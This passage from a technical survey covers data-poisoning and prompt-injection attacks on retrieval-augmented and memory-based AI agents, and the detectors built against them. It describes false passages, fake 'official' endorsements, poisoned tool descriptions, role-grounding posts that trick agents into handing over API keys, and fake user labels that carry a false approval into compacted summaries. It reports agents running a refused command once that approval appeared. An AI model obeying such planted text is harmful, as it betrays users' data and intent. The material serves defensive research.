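- TokenSAR, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its words that gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning

The detector flags a summary if any of these measurements is an outlier compared with the clean runs. With ten clean runs, the usual test counts a value as an outlier if it is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from their average. For activations and embeddings, the value is the distance from the centre of the clean runs.

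The detector caught 2,010 of 2,496 cases, or 80.5%. TokenSAR by itself flagged all of these, while embeddings flagged 1,972 and activations 1,950. Asking the targeted question instead of requesting a summary gave the same total, so a defender may not need to know which question an attacker has chosen. Oddly, the separate counts for TokenSAR and activations also did not change between prompts.

Levi did not measure false positives, but the method is prone to them because it computes the centre from the clean outputs, which draws the centre closer to them than to a new clean output. If ten clean outputs vary independently with total variance $V$, their expected squared distance from their own centre is $0.9V$, but for a new clean output it is $1.1V$. The new output therefore typically lies about 11% further away. If the ten distances are all similar, this difference alone could cause the detector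 to flag it. TokenSAR avoids this problem because it uses no centre, but its false-positive rate is also unknown.

Levi suggests that false passages raise TokenSAR because they contradict the clean ones and make the model less certain. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in short answers. Their poisoned answers had higher average word probabilities than clean ones and varied less when the model answered ten times. Both results can be right, because an outlier test detects unusually low as well as unusually high uncertainty, and summarising a disagreement is a different task from choosing an answer. But a detector that treats only low confidence as suspicious could miss an attack that makes the model more confident.

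### Following the model's attention

As a model writes each word, it computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues use these weights in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) to estimate how much each passage affects the answer. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) averages the weights over all parts of the network, adds up the answer's weights on each passage, and converts the totals to percentages. If the variance of these percentages is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage.

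With ten passages, an even split gives each 10% and a variance of 0. If one passage gets $10+x$ percent and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(x^2+9\left(\frac{x}{9}\right)^2\right)=\frac{x^2}{9}$$

This exceeds 26.2 when $x$ is above 15.4, so the filter acts when one passage gets more than about a quarter of the attention. In the main tests, the filter could remove only one passage per question, and the attacker had planted one.

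The filter needs no examples of attacks. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation above the average variance for clean searches. They tested the filter with four open models and GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of four sets, including RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about the news. The table covers the attack that uses PoisonedRAG's false passages. The removal rates count only attacks that had worked without a defence.

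| | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage removed, Mistral 7B | 95% | 92% | 71% |
| Clean searches that lost a passage, Mistral 7B | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| False passage removed, Llama 2 7B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Clean searches that lost a passage, Llama 2 7B | 9% | 24% | 36% |

The removal rates may overstate how well the filter works. To strengthen the attack, the researchers wrote the false content twice in each poisoned passage, which made it about twice as long as a clean one. A longer passage gets a higher total when the filter adds up the attention on every word. When the filter counted only the five words with the most attention, the removal rate for Llama 2 on the multiple-choice questions fell from 77% to 47%.

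The filter removed a passage from 24% of clean searches on average, but accuracy without an attack fell by only 4 to 6 points. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the other passages usually contained the answer too. They assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer, and acknowledge that the filter may remove correct evidence when very few passages support it. A personal memory often has just one record of a fact, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the filter would affect the playlist count.

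GPT-4o's attention weights are not available, so the researchers ran Mistral 7B on the same passages and used its weights. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on RealtimeQA from 26.6% to 9.2%. A substitute model can therefore be useful, as long as the same passages sway both models. When the researchers optimised false passages to evade the filter by attracting less attention, up to 35% of attacks succeeded, although each passage took hours of computing.

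Ren and colleagues' own detector, D-SCAN, is a simple classifier trained on attention patterns from clean and poisoned runs. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.93 with ten sampled answers per question and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. It did better than RevPRAG in the same test but, unlike the AV Filter, it needs labelled attacks to train on.

### Finding words that recur

The masking example needs a separate run for every word. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use a faster calculation, which gives the influence of every token at once:

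$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is a chosen output. The formula measures how sharply the probability of $y$ would respond to a tiny change in that token. Their detector, TRACE, uses it in two steps:

1. Set $y$ to "Yes, the answer is:" and find the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. Join neighbouring tokens into phrases, and keep the phrases that recur in at least $a_1$ passages.
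2. Set $y$ to each of those phrases in turn and find the three most influential tokens in each passage. Raise an alert if any of them recurs in at least $a_2$ passages.

A defender can run the first step without knowing what answer the attacker wants from the model, and the alert often reveals that answer. In the playlist example, the three false exchanges should make "15" recur.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on the same three datasets as RevPRAG, using six open models, with five false passages and five retrieved passages per question. With $a_1=3$ and $a_2=2$, it caught over 90% of attacks for nearly every model. With both thresholds at 4, it flagged 7.7% of clean searches. Because the thresholds differ, these two results do not describe the same detector. At an intermediate setting of $a_1=4$ and $a_2=3$, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean searches, averaged over three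 models. Removing punctuation from the list of ignored tokens raised the false positive rate to 73%, which suggests that high influence by this measure often has nothing to do with the answer.

An attacker can avoid TRACE by planting only one passage, because nothing then recurs. Chen and colleagues reply that sparse attacks succeed less often. However, in 91 of the 92 successful PoisonedRAG attacks examined in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), at least one planted passage could produce the attacker's answer by itself.

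### Influence is evidence of use, not malice

Karunanidhi's argument about screening text also applies to these detectors. A model's activations, attention weights and gradients depend only on its parameters and the prompt, so they would be the same whether the claim of 15 playlists was true or false.

Only one of the five main studies tested its detector on correct passages chosen to be hard for it. In that study, Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of clean passages in which at least three passages supported the right answer. Across three models, TRACE's false-positive rate was 39% (20 of 51 tests), compared with 13% on ordinary clean searches. In 16 of the 20 false positives, the phrase TRACE singled out matched the correct answer. Chen and colleagues state that TRACE cannot distinguish honest consensus from malicious consensus. They did not test cases where only one record answers the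 question.

| Detector | What the operator needs | Added cost | Test on influential correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | The answering model's activations | About 0.002 seconds per answer, after training | None reported separately |
| CEG-RAG | Its own reranker; the answering model can be behind an interface | No extra language-model calls | Ordinary clean passages only |
| Levi's outlier test | Output text for embeddings, word probabilities for TokenSAR, internal access for activations | A summary for each set of passages, plus up to ten clean runs | None |
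| AV Filter | Attention weights from the answering model or a stand-in | At least one extra run | Ordinary clean searches only, with 24% false positives |
| TRACE | Full access to the model, to compute gradients | About 1 to 9 seconds per question | Agreeing correct passages, with 39% false positives |

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, argue that a detector can separate influence from malice by removing each passage in turn. They expect the removal of a false passage to make the model more certain, which they do not expect of a correct one. Their filter scores passage $i$ as

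$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\,\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is the fall in uncertainty when it is gone. The filter deletes the passage with the highest score. It works through an interface that returns word probabilities, but needs six runs for five passages.

The formula does not fully follow the argument, because its first term rises whenever the answer changes, even if the answer gets worse. If removing the only true playlist record changes "You have 20 playlists" to "I don't know", the similarity might be 0.2, giving a score of at least 0.8. Removing a false record might change "You have 15 playlists" to "You have 20 playlists", with a similarity of 0.95, so the first term would add only 0.05. Removing the false record would have to lower uncertainty by more than 1.5 for that record to score higher than the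 true one. Ren and colleagues found that false passages made their model more confident, which suggests that removing one may raise uncertainty instead.

Kumar and colleagues report that the filter reduced attack success to zero on Natural Questions. They made their false passages by rewriting correct ones, and they say PoisonedRAG is an important attack still to be tested. PoisonedRAG plants several passages that support the same answer, so removing any one of them may not change the model's output.

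A measure of influence can still narrow down what to check. If one of 15 retrieved records produced an answer, the system can check that record's source before replying, and an investigator can start from the same record after an incident.

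## Metadata, source labels and trust scores

A system has to use a record's metadata, such as the author, date, caption or channel, to check its source. Attackers can fill in some of these fields, and what they write affects which records a search returns and which ones the model treats as true. The platform fills in other fields, and these can show where a record came from even when its text looks ordinary.

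### Who fills in each field

Suppose the playlist assistant's browsing agent saves a note from a web page: "Official Spotify summary, updated today: this user has 15 playlists." The page's author chose the words "official" and "updated today", but doesn't control the platform's record of which agent the note came from and when the agent saved it.

| Field | Who normally fills it in | What it can show |
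|---|---|---|
| Caption, tags, tool description | Whoever supplies the item | How the supplier wants the item to be found and used |
| Date or institution named in the text | The text's author | What the author claims |
| "The user prefers…" in a stored memory | The model that writes memories | How the model understood the exchange |
| Account, channel, time of saving | The platform | Which route the text took, and when |

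These fields don't show that a text is true, and neither do the trust levels that Karunanidhi's software, Aegis, assigns by channel. Aegis labels the user's own turns internal and anything from tools, the web or other agents untrusted. A program that writes to the memory can give a record a lower trust level than the program's own but never a higher one, which makes the label hard to fake.

### False captions on unchanged images

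Some systems search collections of images as well as text, and compare the user's question with both the image and its caption. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked such systems by changing only the captions. They assume that the search scores each item as

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,(e_q\cdot e_{\text{img}})+(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot e_{\text{cap}})$$

where $e_q$, $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{cap}}$ are the embeddings of the question, the image and the caption, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the image. If a false caption and a true one are attached to copies of the same image, the first term is equal for both. The caption closer to the question then wins, however small the weight on captions.

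For each question, a language model wrote several captions containing a plausible wrong answer. The attack discarded any caption that did not match the image well enough and kept whichever remaining one was closest to the question. In one example, the question is what style of earrings P. Susheela is wearing, and the planted caption gives the wrong style.

Edemacu and Shokri added one false caption per question to two standard collections, using 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA. The search returned one item per question for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. The table shows how often the search returned a correct image and how often it returned the false caption.

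| Retriever | MultimodalQA: correct image, before / during attack | MultimodalQA: false caption | WebQA: correct image, before / during attack | WebQA: false caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% / 57% | 40% | 66% / 53% | 89% |
| FLAVA | 69% / 44% | 38% | 68% / 54% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP | 98% / 56% | 44% | 79% / 65% | 94% |
| SigLIP | 15% / 1% | 87% | 16% / 14% | 11% |

With CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA as the answering model, the attack reduced accuracy from 60% to 41% on MultimodalQA and from 38% to 8% on WebQA. The abstract's success rate of "up to 91%" comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, which rarely found the correct image there even without an attack. With the other three retrievers, 37% to 53% of attacks on MultimodalQA succeeded. The success rates also seem to include some coincidences, because they count any answer that appears in the false caption. On WebQA, SigLIP returned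 the false caption for only 11% of questions, yet about 25% of the answers counted as successes.

Edemacu and Shokri tested two defences. The first reworded each question before the search, in case the false captions depended on its exact wording. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the search still returned the false caption for 41% of questions, compared with 40% without rewording. The second compared each caption with its image, but the similarity scores of true and false captions largely overlapped for all four retrievers. This is expected because a caption can describe someone's earrings wrongly and still resemble the image, and the attack had already filtered out captions that fitted the image poorly.

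They suggest two other checks but did not test them. The first would compare a caption with particular regions of the image, which might catch the wrong earrings. The second would run several retrievers and look for disagreement, but their results make this less promising. On WebQA, CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP each returned the false caption so often that all three must have returned it on the same questions at least 72% of the time. SigLIP usually disagreed with them, but it seldom found the right image either.

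### Tool descriptions

An agent that can choose between several tools has the same weakness. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), the choice depends almost entirely on each tool's name, description and list of inputs, which the tool's supplier writes. The paper's attack repeatedly revises a tool's name and description, using feedback from a language model, until agents choose the tool more often. In the paper's example, a weather tool renamed "Best-Weather" receives most of the requests.

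*BiasBusters* (2025) scrambled parts of the descriptions of tools that do similar jobs and measured how much models' choices between them changed. With Google's Gemini, scrambling the descriptions and inputs shifted 45% of choices to other tools on average, and scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) optimised the metadata of malicious tools and got agents to use them in 81% to 95% of attempts across ten simulated settings. The agents still completed their main tasks, so users might not notice the attack. Defences written into the agents' prompts did not stop it.

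A reviewer that looks for suspicious wording catches only the more obvious manipulative tool descriptions. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to review tool descriptions using published guidelines on tool poisoning. The model flagged those that made exaggerated claims and disparaged competitors, but passed all those made with MPMA, an earlier attack that uses advertising-style names and descriptions. The review covered only 25 descriptions, but an attacker needs only one that works. In a separate test with ten tools to choose from, a tool using MPMA was chosen for 59% of requests on average, compared with 10% under an even split.

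### Claims to be recent or official

In a plain text collection, an attacker can put the metadata into the text itself. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one passage per question. The passage repeats the question, attributes the correct answer to many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data confirms a different answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites this as a smoother passage of about 30 words.

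Across three datasets and four GPT models, CorruptRAG's passages succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 52% to 83% for a single passage made with the simpler version of PoisonedRAG. A single CorruptRAG passage can override several honest ones because it gives the model a reason to disregard them. For example, an attacker might write that older notes giving a playlist count of 20 are out of date.

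In Zhang and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, a language-model detector caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1% of clean texts. When tested against CorruptRAG, it caught only 10% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. A list of suspicious words would not be much better, because the attack still worked after the researchers removed "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" from its template. The most effective defence they tried was to give the model additional correct evidence, which reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

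*One Shot Dominance* (2025) measured the effect of claimed authority separately. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from its training and changed the correct answers in genuine documents to wrong ones. They made a second version of each false document that added a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The table averages the results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

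| Share of retrieved documents with the correct answer | False document alone | With endorsement and date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 67% | 13% | 45% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |

Without the endorsement, adding correct documents made the attack fail most of the time. With the endorsement, the models still gave the false answer nearly half the time when three quarters of the documents contradicted it. For GPT-4o, the endorsement and date raised the attack's success rate at that proportion from 2.5% to 46%. A majority of correct documents therefore gives much less protection when the false documents are presented as official, even on questions the models could answer unaided.

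### Removing a field and checking a source

One way to find such manipulation is to repeat the search or regenerate the answer without the suspect field. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) sets up this kind of comparison by having a language model rank 100 passages as they are, then again with invented publication dates. The passage ranked last the first time is dated January 1, 2025, and each passage above it is dated a year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage. If the model ranked passages only by recency, the second ranking would be the reverse of the first.

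A defender could strip dates, captions or endorsements and flag any item whose rank then falls sharply. The test would need to balance the order of the items, because models also favour certain positions. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) controls for this in its tests on tools. These experiments measure how much a field influences a model, but not how well a drop in rank separates poisoned items from honest ones. An honest item may depend on its caption as much as a poisoned one does.

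The check should work best when the field ought not to affect the answer. The result of a football vote held in 1992 does not change, so a passage that is preferred only because it claims to have the latest data is suspicious. Dates matter for something like a playlist count, where a memory that ignored them would keep giving old answers. The platform's own timestamps don't solve this, because they show when someone saved a claim, not whether the claim was up to date. Attackers usually plant their records after the legitimate ones, so a rule that prefers the newest record can help them.

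A system could also look up the claimed source, for example by checking whether the named institution published the figure. *One Shot Dominance* recommends examining the evidence behind authoritative statements, live fact-checking, and watching for repeated endorsement templates, but does not test any of these. A lookup could expose an invented endorsement of a public fact, but it would be of little use for a private memory, where the claimed source is often just "the user".

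### Other people's preferences

A memory can also have the correct source label but attribute a preference to the wrong party. Agents now read posts by other agents on sites such as Moltbook and save what seems useful. Bu and colleagues exploit this with what they call a role grounding attack.

In their weather example, the attacker's agent publishes a post recommending a tool called SkyCast. The post quotes a conversation between that agent and its owner, in which a speaker labelled "user" says they prefer SkyCast. The post correctly names its publisher and identifies whose conversation it is. But when another agent reads the post, its memory system may store "the user prefers SkyCast", and in that agent's memory "the user" means its own owner.

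An attack post can be entirely true. The falsehood arises only when the memory system attributes the stated preference to someone else, so the attack is hard to catch beforehand. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the attack posts from all five task categories and passed every one, with a stated confidence of at least 0.98. It did flag every post from an earlier attack that disguised the attacker's text as the user's own instructions.

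Bu and colleagues tested five memory systems with six models as agents. On average, the agents chose the attacker's tool for 92% of requests. In a second version, the quoted user also asks for more accurate results, and according to the tool's description, the tool gives more accurate results if it receives an API key (a private access code) or a phone number. The agents chose the tool and handed over the private information in 70% of these cases.

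The mistake mostly happened when the systems wrote the memory. In the three systems that Bu and colleagues examined closely, between 76% and 99% of the stored records attributed the attacker's preference to the victim's user and didn't mention the attacker. When a record named the right owner, the agent chose the attacker's tool only 8% to 9% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers also had each system label every record "my owner" or "other". One system labeled 92% of the attacker's records "my owner" and the other two labeled all of them that way, so a source field filled in by the model repeated the mistake.

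A short reminder based on the platform's own data worked better. Before each update, the reminder identified the memory system's user and the post's publisher, and stated that "user" in a quotation meant someone in the publisher's conversation. The table shows how often an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the attacker's tool.

| Memory system | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
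| A-MEM | 97% | 6% |
| LangMem | 98% | 12% |
| Mem0 | 98% | 55% |
| Hindsight | 80% | 32% |
| MemOS | 99% | 57% |

With the reminder, the rate at which A-MEM and LangMem followed the attacker fell to about chance, while Mem0 and MemOS still followed the attacker more than half the time. Each of these figures comes from one run of 110 requests, and the attacker did not adapt to the reminder. The result still supports using platform data when a memory is written, since the platform already had the correct publisher and the memory systems failed to use it.

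### Ranking by trust

Karunanidhi tried to use the platform's labels during retrieval. Since the write screen had stopped none of the 360 false memories, Aegis needed some way to rank them below genuine ones. It adds a bonus for trust to each record's similarity score:

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)+\dots$$

Here $\tau$ is 0 for an untrusted record and 0.7 for an internal one, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. The remaining terms represent factors such as age and past usefulness, and they cancel out when two records have the same values for them.

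An untrusted false record $p$ then outranks an internal genuine record $g$ when

$$w_s\,\text{sim}(q,p)>w_s\,\text{sim}(q,g)+0.7\,w_t$$

Subtracting the genuine record's similarity term and dividing by $w_s$ gives the lead in similarity that the false record needs:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)-\text{sim}(q,g)>\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the default weights, $w_t=0.15$ and $w_s=0.60$, this margin is 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false records led by 0.32 because they repeated the question's wording, so the trust bonus was too small to offset their lead. Accuracy was 0.317 with the defence and 0.300 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A false record still ranked first for 87% of questions.

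Raising $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowering $w_s$ to 0.45 increases the margin to 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544, well above 0.32. With these weights, a false record ranked first for only 2% of questions. Accuracy rose to 0.475, still far below the 0.850 that the memory achieved before the attack.

In that experiment, only the poisoned records carried the untrusted label, so the label identified the false records perfectly. Karunanidhi therefore ran two more tests. In the first, harmless untrusted records made up 18.7% of the memory and about 94% of all untrusted records. The raised weights still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. However, none of the harmless untrusted records contained an answer, so hiding them removed distractions without losing anything useful.

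The second test had no poisoned records but put the untrusted label on the records that held the answers. Without trust weighting, accuracy was 0.858. With the raised weights, the search returned none of these records for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 0.0417, or five correct answers. The model gave a "don't know" answer to 96% of the questions.

An example with invented similarities shows why. The false record has the measured lead of 0.32 over the true one.

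| Record | Trust label | Similarity | Score, default weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 playlists (true) | Internal | 0.60 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
| 15 playlists (false) | Untrusted | 0.92 | 0.552 | 0.414 |
| 20 playlists (true) | Untrusted | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.270 |
| Chamomile tea before bed | Internal | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.290 |

The raised weights rank the true internal record above the false one, as intended, but they also rank the tea record above the true playlist record when the true one arrives through an untrusted channel. In a memory of about 250 exchanges per question, 15 internal records will nearly always score higher than the true one and fill all 15 places. This could easily happen in practice, for example if the assistant asked Spotify for the playlist count through a tool. Aegis would label the answer untrusted, although it would be the best evidence available.

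The same arithmetic shows that the raised weights don't exclude all poison. In the table, an internal record needs a similarity of 0.06 to outrank the true untrusted record, but 0.38 to outrank the false one. If fewer than 15 internal records reach 0.38, the false record gets a place. In the original attack, poison still filled 8.8% of the places under the raised weights, which is more than one record per question on average. The raised weight excluded honest evidence more thoroughly than text written to match the question, although Karunanidhi calls it a hard exclusion filter.

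Karunanidhi tested only two settings of this formula but concludes that none is usable, and the argument about the settings in between is reasonable. The margin must exceed 0.32 to stop this attack, and at that margin an honest untrusted record with a similarity of 0.60 would rank below every internal record above 0.28. Many memories about one person's life will contain 15 such records, though how many do depends on the embedding model and the user. The damage also grows with the share of evidence that arrives through untrusted channels. If that share is 10%, Karunanidhi expects the system to fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

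Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead, which would limit how many of the retrieved places untrusted content can take and keep some places open for it. An attacker could not exceed the quota by copying the question, and the quota would not exclude honest untrusted evidence altogether. But Karunanidhi has not built or tested one, and its value would depend on the limit. Three false records took three of the 15 places in the original attack, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. With a limit of one, the false playlist record would still take the only place open to untrusted content, because it is closer to the question than an honest untrusted record.

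### Trust scores based on content

A trust score can also come from a model's judgement of the record. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tried this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), on agents that answer questions about patients' health records. The attacks contained instructions to use one patient's data in place of another's, which should have made them easier to spot than a plain false claim.

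The defence gives each candidate memory a score from 0 to 1. A guard model checks whether the agent's code is safe and fits the question, and whether the answer is right. Other checks look for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's identity to another's. The system stores only records with high scores, lowers the scores as records age, and ignores any record whose score falls below a threshold. It could also compare answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a working hospital system would not have.

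The results depended almost entirely on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 poisoned and 28 harmless, and gave all 82 a score of 1.0. The poisoned ones contained the marker "Knowledge:", which was on the first screen's list of suspicious phrases.

These 82 records all had the same score, so no threshold could have separated them, even with the better calibration that Sunil and colleagues recommend. They also suggest checking a claimed change of patient identity against a protected database, which would add evidence that the attacker cannot write. Aegis's label is similarly protected, because rewording a record does not change the channel it came through. An attacker can raise a content-based score, however, by finding wording that the guard model rates as trustworthy.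 Lowering scores with age does not correct this, because a newly planted record starts with full trust while older genuine records have already lost some of theirs.

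## Summaries and the loss of origin

A source label protects a system only while it stays attached to the claim it describes. When a model summarises a conversation, many systems store the summary without the source labels of the original messages. A claim from a web page can then look the same as a remark by the user, and a detector that reads only the summary cannot distinguish the two.

### How a web page's claim becomes a fact

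Suppose the playlist assistant opens a web page whose author claims that the user has 15 playlists, and the conversation later grows long enough for compaction.

| Step | What the system holds | Evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the page | A message of the type "tool result" that contains the claim | Message type, web address, time |
| The software prepares the conversation for the summariser | A list of typed messages, or one long text with a printed label before each message | Complete in the list, only the label in the text |
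| The model writes the summary | "User has 15 playlists on Spotify" | None, unless the model mentions the page |
| The software discards the old messages | The summary | None |
| The agent continues | The summary, often in the position of a user message | A false sign that the user is the source |

This can happen without any malfunction. A summariser has to shorten the text and can easily leave out "according to a web page", just as harmless summarisers drop other caveats. The last step then misleadingly labels the summary as a user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the software inserted the summary this way every time.

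Long-term memories can lose their origin in the same way. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page that recommends a workflow, which the memory writer then stores as the user's own. They tested six open models of up to 14 billion parameters as memory writers, on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office work. Between 96% and 100% of the memories made from hostile text presented it as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The prompt asked for helpful memories but did not ask the models to track sources, so these rates apply to a careless design.

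With one of the smaller models, only 8% of the attacks led to a harmful action, although 99% of the memories misattributed the text. A test that counted only harmful actions would have made these memories look nearly clean.

### What a detector can still find in the summary

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any checker that sees only text and has no record of who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the checker accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from the attacker's imitation. Then

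$$p_L-p_A\le\mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text the checker reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a summariser mentions the source in 15% of summaries when the playlist count came from a hostile page and in 5% when it came from Spotify, and the summaries are otherwise alike. The total variation distance between the two distributions of summaries is then 0.10, so a checker that accepts 95% of the genuine counts must also accept at least 85% of the false ones. A stronger model cannot do better, because the limit depends only on how much the two distributions differ.

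The same limit applies to a screen that reads the original passage, but the attacker has to imitate honest writing to evade it. Compaction removes that difficulty because the summariser rewrites the attacker's claim and the honest ones in the same style.

Instructions are easier to recognise, because a legitimate document seldom contains orders addressed to an AI system. Fei and colleagues had two recent OpenAI models summarise sessions that contained injected instructions, such as one to send money to an attacker's account. In 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, email address or web address, the models marked it as suspicious. When an account number appeared as ordinary data, the models mostly left it unmarked.

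Fei and colleagues then tested the consequences with Progent, a tool that determines from the user's request which actions an agent may take. They set it to write new rules for each request. In each session, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different number, the attacker's, as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent, and Progent treated the summary as the user's words. Its rules allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and 59% with another. The rules never allowed that payment when Progent was given what the user had written.

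A warning in the summary helps if the summariser includes one. In another test, the researchers added one sentence to the summary flagging the attacker's account or address as a possible injection, and changed nothing else. The share of rule sets that named the account or address fell from 61% to 39%.

### Repetition taken as importance

A summariser may treat repetition as a sign of importance. One type of attack in MPBench exploits this by repeating a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, across the material an agent reads. Dash and colleagues found that the claim reached memory in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.17% on Hermes. Of the claims that reached memory, 11.31% on OpenClaw and 69.86% on Hermes influenced a later session, so about 5% and 60% of the attacks succeeded at both stages.

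Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The main results don't compare repeated claims with the same claims made only once, so they show that the attack works but not how much of its success comes from repetition.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), a study of coding agents, found that repeating planted text could make it less effective. The text, a false statement that the user had approved a command, reached the summary in every run, whether it appeared once or four times. But its average prominence there, on a five-point scale, was 2.8 when repeated and 3.5 when stated once. Agents ran the command in none of five trials with the repeated version and two of five with the single one. Dabirsiaghi suggests that the summariser treated identical lines as boilerplate. The trials are few, and the same model wrote the summaries, rated them and acted on them. Dash and colleagues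 measured whether a claim got into memory, whereas in Dabirsiaghi's test it always did, and the differences were in its prominence and whether agents acted on it.

The number of separate origins behind a claim is more useful to a defender than the number of copies. Software can count ten copies from one website as one source, as long as it still has the original messages. A summary reduces the ten copies to one sentence and removes the repetition that suggested someone was pushing the claim.

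Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a text long enough to trigger compaction while the text is still in the conversation. In Dabirsiaghi's trials, a statement near the end of the session was more prominent in the summary than one placed three quarters of the way through, and agents acted on the later statement in four of five trials. A log of outside content that arrived shortly before each compaction would give an investigator a short list to check first.

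### Outside text that poses as the user

Dabirsiaghi's main finding concerns the second row of the table, where the harness prepares the conversation for the summariser. The harness is the software that runs the tools and manages the messages around the model. Some harnesses join all the messages into one text, with a label before each one naming the speaker. If a web page contains a fake user label, the summariser receives it in exactly the same form as a real one. Other harnesses pass on a list of messages in which the speaker is a separate field that text from a web page cannot change.

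Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in the input to the summarisers of nine coding agents, using each agent's real summary prompt and method of preparing messages. Three models each wrote five summaries per agent.

| How the harness passes on the conversation | Coding agent | Summaries that attributed the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| One text with printed labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
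| One text with printed labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One text with printed labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Typed messages | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

In a separate test with pi's summary prompt, the summary attributed the planted text to the user 87% of the time when the text included the imitation label and 6% of the time when it didn't. A harness can therefore prevent most of these misattributions by escaping outside text, which means altering anything in it that resembles a label before it joins the messages.

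Despite the zeros, Codex's summaries usually kept the planted approval, but they recorded it as the content of a document, which Dabirsiaghi did not count as a false attribution. A false fact can do harm even if the summary does not attribute it to the user. If the summary lists 15 playlists among the known facts, the assistant will probably repeat the number. Codex can therefore score zero here even though Fei and colleagues found that summaries written with its prompt passed on an attacker's account number as plain data.

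The 6% rate is also much lower than the rates Xu and colleagues found, although their attacks did not depend on imitation labels. Dabirsiaghi used stronger models, and coding agents' summary prompts differ from a prompt that asks only for helpful memories. The two studies also used different attacks and definitions of a false attribution, so neither study gives a rate that applies to summarisers in general.

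Once a claim is in a summary, further compaction does not remove it. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times each. After the first round, the claim's presence or absence never changed, and its attribution to the user changed in only two conversations. A check is therefore most useful at the first compaction, while the original messages still exist.

Dabirsiaghi also ran complete sessions in pi. In three of six sessions with the false approval, the agent refused a command from a web page before compaction and ran it afterwards. This happened in none of the five comparison sessions that reached that point. In one of the three, the agent had read the script behind the command and noted several security problems. The summary kept these problems but added that the user had now approved the command, so someone who read only the summary would have seen a careful review followed by the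 user's consent.

### Checking the summary against the conversation

Although the summary has lost the evidence of where its claims came from, the harness still has the real user turns when the summariser finishes. Dabirsiaghi's check compares every claim that the summary attributes to the user with those turns and with the outside text. If a claim resembles the outside text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the check relabels it as unattributed rather than deleting it, so a mistake does less harm.

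| Setting | False attributions caught | Legitimate claims demoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 6% |
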